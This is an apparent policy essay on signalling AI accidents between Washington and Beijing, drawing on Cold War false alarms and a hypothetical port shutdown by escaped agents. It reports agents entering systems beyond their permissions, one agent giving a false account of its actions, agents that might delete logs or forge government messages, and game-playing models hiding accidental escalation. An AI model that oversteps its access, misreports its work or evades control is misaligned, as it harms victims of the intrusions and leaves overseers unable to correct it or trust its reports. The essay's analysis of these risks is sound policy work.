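Take some invented figures. After an honest accident, the government responsible sends a notice 80% of the time. After a real attack, the attacker sends a false one 40% of the time. The chance of an attack, given a notice, is then

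(10 × 0.40) ÷ (10 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.80) ≈ 83%.

If faking a notice is costly and attackers do it only 5% of the time, the chance is

(10 × 0.05) ÷ (10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.80) ≈ 38%.

The same result in whole numbers, for 1,000 attacks and 100 accidents:

| | Cheap to fake | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|
| False notices from attackers | 400 | 50 |
| Honest notices after accidents | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of an attack after a notice | about 83% | about 38% |
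| Chance of an attack if no notice arrives | about 97% | about 98% |

A notice that is easy to fake hardly changes Beijing's opinion, even though honest governments send it twice as often as attackers do. If the notice is hard to fake, Beijing can conclude that an accident is more likely than an attack. The remaining 38% chance of attack is still frightening, but it is low enough to justify waiting for more evidence. Attackers would have to fake the notice less than 1% of the time to bring that chance down to 10%.

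The burden of providing evidence can also discourage honest governments. If only 40% of them were willing to accept it, there would be 40 honest notices and 50 false ones, and the chance of an attack after a notice would be about 56%. The most useful evidence is therefore hard for an attacker to provide but fairly easy for a government that has had an accident.

Attackers have good reasons to lie. *Can you have it both ways* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) notes that many analysts think a state can avoid retaliation and international blame by not claiming responsibility for a hostile act. Governments also deny acts that everyone can see. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus) gives the example of Russia, which in 2014 denied, despite overwhelming evidence, that its forces were helping separatists in eastern Ukraine.

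A false excuse may help a government even if the victim does not believe it. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) reports survey experiments on alleged military aggression and human rights abuses, one with the American public and another with foreign policy professionals from around the world. Respondents were less willing to punish a foreign government if it denied the allegation or cited extenuating circumstances. When an international organisation contradicted the government, a denial lost all of its effect, but an excuse lost only part.

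A state that claims an accident is doing something more like making an excuse than issuing a denial, since it admits the act and disputes only the blame. The respondents were bystanders, so the experiments cannot show what Beijing would believe about its own ports, but they suggest that an attacker could falsely claim an accident to weaken support in other countries for sanctions.

### What makes a notice costly to fake

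An attacker would want the ports to stay closed, so if Washington helps to reopen them, it gives up what an attack would have gained. The developer can shut down its agents and withdraw the model from all customers until it finds the fault, which would cost it revenue that Beijing could roughly estimate. These steps are most convincing as evidence of an accident when they are taken early, because after five days an attacker might already have all the delay it wanted and could stop without losing anything.

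Washington could also give China a full list of the systems the agents had entered, including break-ins that Chinese technicians had not yet discovered. An attacker would want to keep some of these secret for later use. Beijing could compare the list with its own records, so Washington should mark it as provisional in case the developer has missed a break-in.

Logs are less convincing on their own, because a government with three days to prepare could forge them. Developers could make forgery harder by depositing a digital fingerprint of their logs with an outside body every day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. Beijing could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the log after the ports stopped, but it could not rule out that somebody had directed the agents through a channel the log did not record.

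In an unofficial exercise, American and Chinese experts discussed a scenario in which one country's weapon killed the other's pilot because of an algorithmic error. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an anonymous former senior American official recalls that the participants quickly recognised that "nobody's going to believe either side". The official thought a country could prove the death was an accident only if it had already done an immense amount of work on safety standards and transparency.

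The group then discussed how each military should investigate its own accidents, since neither would let the other country lead an investigation. They wanted to assure the rival that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. This is one participant's memory of a role-play, but it fits the calculation that safety work done before a crisis is expensive, and a government planning to fake an accident would have to pay for it well in advance.

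*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, describes continuing unofficial talks in which Chinese and American experts discuss loss of control over AI. Some Chinese advisers would therefore know that AI agents can escape, but they would still have to persuade leaders who were expecting a war.

### Where the Cold War comparison fails

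A false missile alarm is soon disproved. An officer who believed the warning screens in June 1980 would have learned the truth within half an hour, when no warhead landed. The AI agents at the port, by contrast, could remain active for days. A night without failures would not prove they were gone, and each new failure would seem to contradict the notice that the incident was an accident.

The right way to stop the agents also depends on whether they are intentionally resisting control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends measures like a circuit breaker for accidental loss of control, and escalating measures against a system that intentionally resists. The developer may not know at first which problem it has. If it chooses the milder measures and the agents evade them, the damage will continue while Washington is assuring Beijing that the developer is handling the problem.

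The officers who discovered the errors behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 worked for the government and could report them immediately. A private company that discovered an AI accident would have to decide whether to tell Washington, probably after consulting its lawyers. The company would also control most of the evidence, so Washington would have to rely on its account when talking to Beijing.

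Intent is harder to check than the existence of a missile. Petrov needed to know whether five missiles were in the air, and radar would have settled that within minutes, but no sensor can detect whether an American official gave an order. The port accident is in this respect more like the shooting down of flight 007 or the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, where everyone agreed that the damage was real but argued about what the people responsible had meant to do.

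The AI system may also interfere with the investigation. The faulty chip of 1980 put random numbers on the screens, but it couldn't alter the satellite data that exposed the error. OpenAI's agents changed settings on the company's computers in July 2026, and another agent later gave a false account of what it had done. An agent still running could delete logs or send Beijing a convincing message in the government's name.

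Before trying to shut the agents down, the developer should therefore copy its logs to a machine they cannot reach. The two governments would also need a channel with its own equipment and codes agreed in advance, both of which the 1963 hotline had for other reasons.

### Where an AI accident is easier to handle

Much of the damage may be reversible. A port can restore its schedules from a backup and unload the ships a few days late, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Beijing therefore loses less by waiting for an explanation than it would during a suspected missile attack. That advantage shrinks if the agents wreck machinery and disappears if they kill people.

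An AI accident may also leave better evidence than the Cold War false alarms did. Engineers could not reproduce the 1979 failure, and researchers still have no photographs of the clouds that probably caused the Soviet alarm in 1983. An AI developer may have a record of every instruction and command, and can run the same model again. Ortega cautions that current methods cannot reliably explain why an AI system made a particular decision. That limit matters less to Beijing than to an engineer, because Beijing most urgently needs to know whether a person gave the order.

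A port stoppage should also give leaders at least some hours to reconsider their first ideas, whereas a missile warning allows half an hour or less. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that leaders under such time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

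Not every AI incident would allow this extra time. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an advanced AI system from a third country that accumulates resources on stock markets and tries to reach critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to act together. Even when leaders have more time, they may not believe they do. If Chinese commanders think the port stoppage is the first stage of an attack on their forces, they will feel they must act at once, although nothing physical requires it.

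### Exercises and experiments

In the second half of RAND's exercises about a huge, unexplained cyberattack on the United States, which was set a week after the first, the organisers told players that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were now spreading around the world and taking over factories. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wished they already had a back channel to China. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency, although threatening China would make it harder to get its help.

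The players wanted to counterattack the agents too. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised so much of the world's telecommunications that ordinary messages would be unreliable.

The players also asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with the AI laboratories. In the port scenario, the best-informed experts would work for the company whose agents had caused the damage. The exercise made attribution easier than it would be in reality, because the organisers gave the players the answer after a week.

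In a Stanford experiment, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president during a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait, which included an accident that killed Chinese citizens (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine*, 2024). The Hoover Institution ran the game used in the experiment from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*).

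The teams first decided how the navy should use a new AI system for defending ships. The organisers randomly varied the system's tested accuracy (70–85% or 95–99%) and how well its crew was trained. In the second part, the system fired on boats of China's maritime militia and caused heavy casualties. All the teams learned that it had not performed as intended.

Some teams then heard that China was claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan. Others heard that China had condemned the United States but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn from the American ships. China's behaviour affected the teams' recommendations, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on them.

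The teams knew their own side had made the mistake, but they still judged the situation largely by what China did next. If Chinese officials think similarly, how American forces move after the port accident could matter as much as the wording of the notice. The experiment did not test whether a victim would believe an accident claim, because every team played the country that had fired.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested accidents more directly, but with AI models as the players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. The players could make a public statement every turn, yet no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate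 acts. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose an action short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

These results are little evidence of how human leaders would act, and newer models may behave differently. The game also rewarded players for gaining territory, so a model that gained from an accident had no obvious reason to disavow it. But governments already use such models for analysis, and Payne's results are a reason not to assume that an AI adviser will suggest sending an accident notice.

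### Threats to sabotage rival AI projects

Some researchers argue that rivals could prevent dangerous AI accidents by threatening to sabotage reckless projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a version of this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They reason that a country with sole control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could dominate all the others, and that no rival would trust its promises not to. The fastest route to superintelligence is to let AI systems do AI research without human help, but this is also a likely way to lose control of them, which would endanger everyone.

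Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to threaten such a project whatever anyone recommends, because large data centres are hard to hide and most AI companies have poor security. They want governments to make these threats more predictable by explaining which activities they consider intolerable, responding in gradual steps and accepting inspections. A government that expected sabotage would then have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods and let others verify that it had.

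Some evidence supports the claim that rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the US–China race mathematically. In its simplest version, both countries choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In a role-playing game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. Neither result shows that threatening sabotage makes anyone safer, and the RAND model becomes less stable when pre-emptive strikes are possible.

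Wildeford criticizes sabotage as a deterrent in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence and that attacks would be harder to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would stop a project in advance instead of punishing an attack, so it would work even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

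This reply creates a problem for accident notices, because if states may secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, any unexplained failure at a data centre will look like the work of a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states can use early, limited sabotage to warn a government that it has crossed a line. Beijing could easily mistake the stoppage at its ports for such a warning.

A more serious objection is that the threat of sabotage discourages disclosure. If loss of control justifies sabotage, a government that reports escaped agents gives its rival a reason to attack and a target, because a useful notice identifies the developer and the model. In the port scenario, Washington would be tempted to wait, or to describe the incident as an ordinary software fault. The developer would have the same reason to hide the problem from Washington.

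Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss this objection. Inspections would answer part of it, since inspectors could watch a huge data centre without relying on its owner's honesty. But inspectors would be much less likely to notice a few hundred agents leaving a routine test. The two governments could also promise never to treat a prompt accident report as grounds for sabotage, and threaten only developers that continued the dangerous work. However, a rival would be most tempted to break that promise after the worst accidents, the ones it most needs to hear about.

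## Which responses to an AI incident would signal danger

After an AI accident, outsiders can observe some of what officials and engineers do, but not what they intend. The cases since 1967 suggest nine signs of danger. Some, such as an alert at air bases, point to a higher risk of war. Others suggest a similar accident will happen again, because nobody has found the fault or other developers have not heard about it.

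| Group | Danger sign | Case behind it | Reassuring opposite | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The victim hears late | Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow admitted the accident (1986) | Moscow reported the fire on K-219 the same day (1986) | Dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice |
| Disclosure | Outsiders reveal the accident first | Brezhnev relied on press reports about the American false alarm (1979) | American officials explained the flights towards the *Liberty* before Moscow asked (1967) | Whether the victim already knew when the story appeared |
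| Disclosure | Officials deny the accident, then admit it | Moscow denied shooting down flight 007 (1983) | An early message that lists what is still unknown | Successive official statements |
| Interpretation | Officials blame a rival before the evidence is in | Washington and Beijing took positions on the Hainan collision before hearing each other (2001) | Washington waited for firm findings on the election hacking (2016) | Dates of the accusation and of the technical findings |
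| Interpretation | Only the party at fault examines the evidence | China rejected the American account of the Belgrade bombing (1999) | Russia handed over flight 007's recorder tapes (1993) | Who investigated, for how long and with what access |
| Posture | Forces go on alert without explanation | Soviet crews armed aircraft during Able Archer (1983) | Perroots advised against an American alert in reply (1983) | Satellite images, and movements of ships and aircraft |
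| Posture | Leaders remove human checks or authorise force in advance | Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any further intruders (1983) | American officers had to compare warnings with sensor data (after June 1980) | Directives, exercises and staffing |
| Development | Engineers restart or speed up a system before finding the fault | False warnings returned after NORAD restored its computers (1980) | NORAD moved its tests to a separate computer (1980) | Release dates and stated reasons for resuming |
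| Development | Officials hide a near miss or punish whoever reported it | The Soviet satellite alarm stayed secret and Petrov got no recognition (1983) | Two senators published an account of the American false alarms (1980) | Dismissals, lawsuits and withheld records |

One cause can produce several of these signs at once, as with the KGB's lists in 1983, so observers should not simply add them up. For example, a company that has not noticed an accident will report it late, and a journalist may well find it first.

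### Late notices and leaks

A company that searches its old records for incidents will send more late notices than one that doesn't. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach two to four months after it happened. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", including a second case that involved the Australian government. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) explains that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity over recent months and contacting the organisations affected.

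The delay before a victim learns of an intrusion includes the time the company takes to notice it and the time it then takes to tell the victim. Suppose one company notices an intrusion after 60 days and tells the victim the next day, while another notices after one day and stays silent for 60. Both victims wait 61 days, but the first company has poor monitoring and the second has hidden an accident. Outsiders usually need the company's records to distinguish the two cases, so reporting rules should require both the date the company noticed the intrusion and the date it told the victim.

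In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers had revealed it. Slow detection cannot explain that delay, which is probably the clearest danger sign among the companies' disclosures in 2026. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for reporting such incidents.

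The false report about the Chinese ship also became public through a leak. Leaks can mislead observers because one government may have already told the other privately, but there is no public evidence that Washington told Beijing.

No official denial of a 2026 incident seems to have proved false, as Moscow's did after flight 007. If statements do change, observers should look at what changed. A company that raises its count of affected systems from 40 to 100 is probably still investigating, but a government that first denies and then admits a part in an accident has either lied or spoken before it knew the facts.

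### Blame and independent checks

Interpretations of AI incidents in 2026 were mostly reassuring. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Chinese state media attributed the false ship report to American carelessness. Neither incident had damaged Chinese systems, so this was an easy test. A quick accusation is not always a bad sign, since a government may have good evidence that it has to keep secret.

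OpenAI gave the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research six days to examine its records of the break-in. Critics thought this was too little time and access. An outside investigation can give false reassurance if the company chooses what the investigators see, so observers should ask which records the investigators could read and whether they could publish freely.

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has since begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's. Nobody has published a comparable inquiry into the false ship report, although three senators asked for one.

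### Military posture

Neither country appears to have put forces on alert because of the summer incidents. But the United States was already expanding its military use of AI. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. In a June memorandum, President Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises the memorandum.

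Faster adoption need not mean fewer human checks, since the memorandum also requires AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and holds commanders accountable for them. The new weapons directive could make the rules on human approval stricter or looser, so an observer would need to compare it with the old one.

Human review can also become less thorough while the number of reviewers stays the same. If an officer who used to check 20 AI-assisted reports in an eight-hour shift now has to check 200, the time for each report falls from 24 minutes to 2.4, even though the rules still require a human to check them.

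Another provision could delay the response to an accident. It requires anyone, including the company that made the system, to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on. This stops a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of a war, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault would apparently also need permission to fix it.

Military alerts are also ambiguous. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its readiness and told Moscow why. An alert explained in this way is less worrying than one the rival has to discover for itself, as American intelligence discovered the Soviet alert in November 1983.

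### Restarts, secrecy and reprisals

Restarting a system soon after an incident can be reckless. Anthropic did the opposite when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. An early restart may be justified, however, if engineers have to run the faulty system to find the fault. NORAD ran its system for this reason in June 1980, but false warnings could still reach the bomber crews.

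Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. NPR reports their accounts and the company's. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still read because of earlier work. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies punishing anyone for raising concerns.

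Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Even proof that the researchers broke a rule would not show why OpenAI dismissed them, since an employer can use a real violation as a pretext. The investigators who questioned Petrov about his missing notes also had a valid complaint. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the three say their dismissal has made former colleagues more cautious.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, points out that Californian law protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or within their company. It does not protect those who tell a private safety organisation, and he thinks it probably shouldn't. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Whether METR keeps its access, and whether OpenAI's remaining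 staff still talk to it freely, will be better evidence than either side's statements.

The Pentagon's silence about the Chinese ship is closer to the Soviet secrecy of 1983. This silence is most dangerous if analysts in other commands, who may use similar chatbots, never hear what went wrong.

### Whether rivalry makes losing control more likely

A developer that fears its competitors has reasons to hide an accident, restart quickly and keep outsiders away. Each of these makes it more likely that somebody will eventually lose control of an AI system. Some invented figures show what silence can cost. Suppose six developers use test software with the same flaw, and each has a 5% chance per month of letting agents escape. One of them has an accident and says nothing for three months. In that time the other five will have on average

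5 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.75

accidents. If the company had warned them within a week, and they had fixed the flaw immediately, the average would have been about 0.06.

The opposing argument is that a serious scare changes what rivals want. The hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. They could agree without trusting each other because each might need a warning next time. But both sides have to know about the scare. The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 led to no joint rules because the US government had not heard of it. Concealing an accident can therefore prevent the restraint it might otherwise have produced.

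Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to attract staff. He admits that commercial competition can also cause a race to the bottom and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He wants to slow AI development but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which is the kind of reasoning that makes people worry about rivalry.

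Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that one country can slow down for long enough on its own. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and Dario Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If safety required five extra years, for example, the United States could use up its whole lead and still need at least four years of Chinese restraint. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

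Supporters of either view can explain almost any event afterwards, so it is useful to write down what each predicts.

| After an incident | If rivalry mainly brings concealment and haste | If a shared scare brings restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the rival | After a leak, or never | Before the press reports it, with technical details |
| Pace of development | Unchanged or faster, with the rival as the excuse | A developer accepts a costly delay and others match it |
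| Rules | Voluntary promises with no deadlines | Duties with deadlines and outside checks |
| Crisis channel | An announcement, but no staff | A staffed line that both sides test |
| People who report faults | They lose their jobs or their access | They keep both and get legal protection |

An event is evidence for one view only if it is more likely under that view than under the other. Vague promises in the first weeks are likely under both, because they calm the public and commit governments to almost nothing. The restraint view also needs a time limit, or its supporters can always reply that it is too early to judge. Judging by the Cold War examples, an accident in July 2026 should have led to an agreed text by December 2026 and a working hotline by about May 2027.

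### What the summer 2026 incidents changed

Several of the responses that people connect with the summer incidents began earlier or had other causes.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the summer incidents |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement to hold AI talks | May | None, because it came first |
| Order to speed up military use of AI | June | None apparent, and it came before the break-in at Hugging Face |
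| Letter from AI company staff asking for slower development | July | Strong |
| OpenAI's promise of more access for evaluators | September | Strong |
| AI incident channel | September | Probable, but not the only cause |
| White House accord with AI companies | September | Probable, at least for part of the text |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access in evaluations | By October | Direct |
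| New American restrictions on AI chips | November | None apparent |
| Anthropic's training delay | November | Amodei denies one, but indirect influence is possible |

Fear of a powerful model, rather than an accident, restarted the talks between Washington and Beijing. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (14 July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander identify Anthropic's announcement of 7 April as the turning point. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two governments might also contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened, but think it premature to expect a formal crisis mechanism.

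Ten weeks later the governments went further and agreed to set up the incident channel, probably in part because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The September summit also provided evidence for the opposite view. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to better relations. However, the restrictions are weak evidence about safety, because the United States had been limiting chip sales for years before these incidents, and a government can compete over chips and still exchange warnings about accidents.

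### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

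The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of this kind, which is probably why this commitment was included.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At that point, people holding either view of rivalry could call the accord a success.

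It has since become somewhat more specific. On 3 December the White House said the six companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make it possible to tell when a company has broken its promise, which slightly supports the restraint view. Congress still hasn't passed any of the main bills that would turn such promises into law.

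### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no safety or security incident caused the delay.

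The denial makes the delay poor evidence that accidents bring restraint. Amodei was also worried about the pace of AI before the break-in, and had argued in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. But the summer incidents may have influenced the decision indirectly, by raising the standard Anthropic thought it had to meet. They had also made slowing down more respectable within the industry. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter, and in September Amodei published a first essay calling for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

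How much the six-week delay matters depends on the measure. It is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and Amodei called it very substantial. But Lifland and colleagues estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments can be right because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and competitors are still training their own models.

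Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. OpenAI responded to the same pressures on the day of Amodei's essay, when its leaders suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the two responses together, but Anthropic has already accepted some delay, whereas OpenAI's limits would apply only if others agreed.

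So far, the summer incidents have had a clearer effect on how companies test their models and who they allow to check them than on how fast they build them. The haste view better predicted the late notices and the military's silence, while the restraint view better predicted the channel and the outside evaluators. Neither the channel nor the evaluators have yet faced a serious test.

Anthropic's restart in January will help show whether the restraint view or the haste view is right. The restraint view would gain support if the company published evidence that its security and alignment had improved, or delayed the restart because they had not. A restart on schedule without such evidence would fit either view. Abandoning the extra safety work because a competitor had moved ahead would be strong evidence for the haste view.
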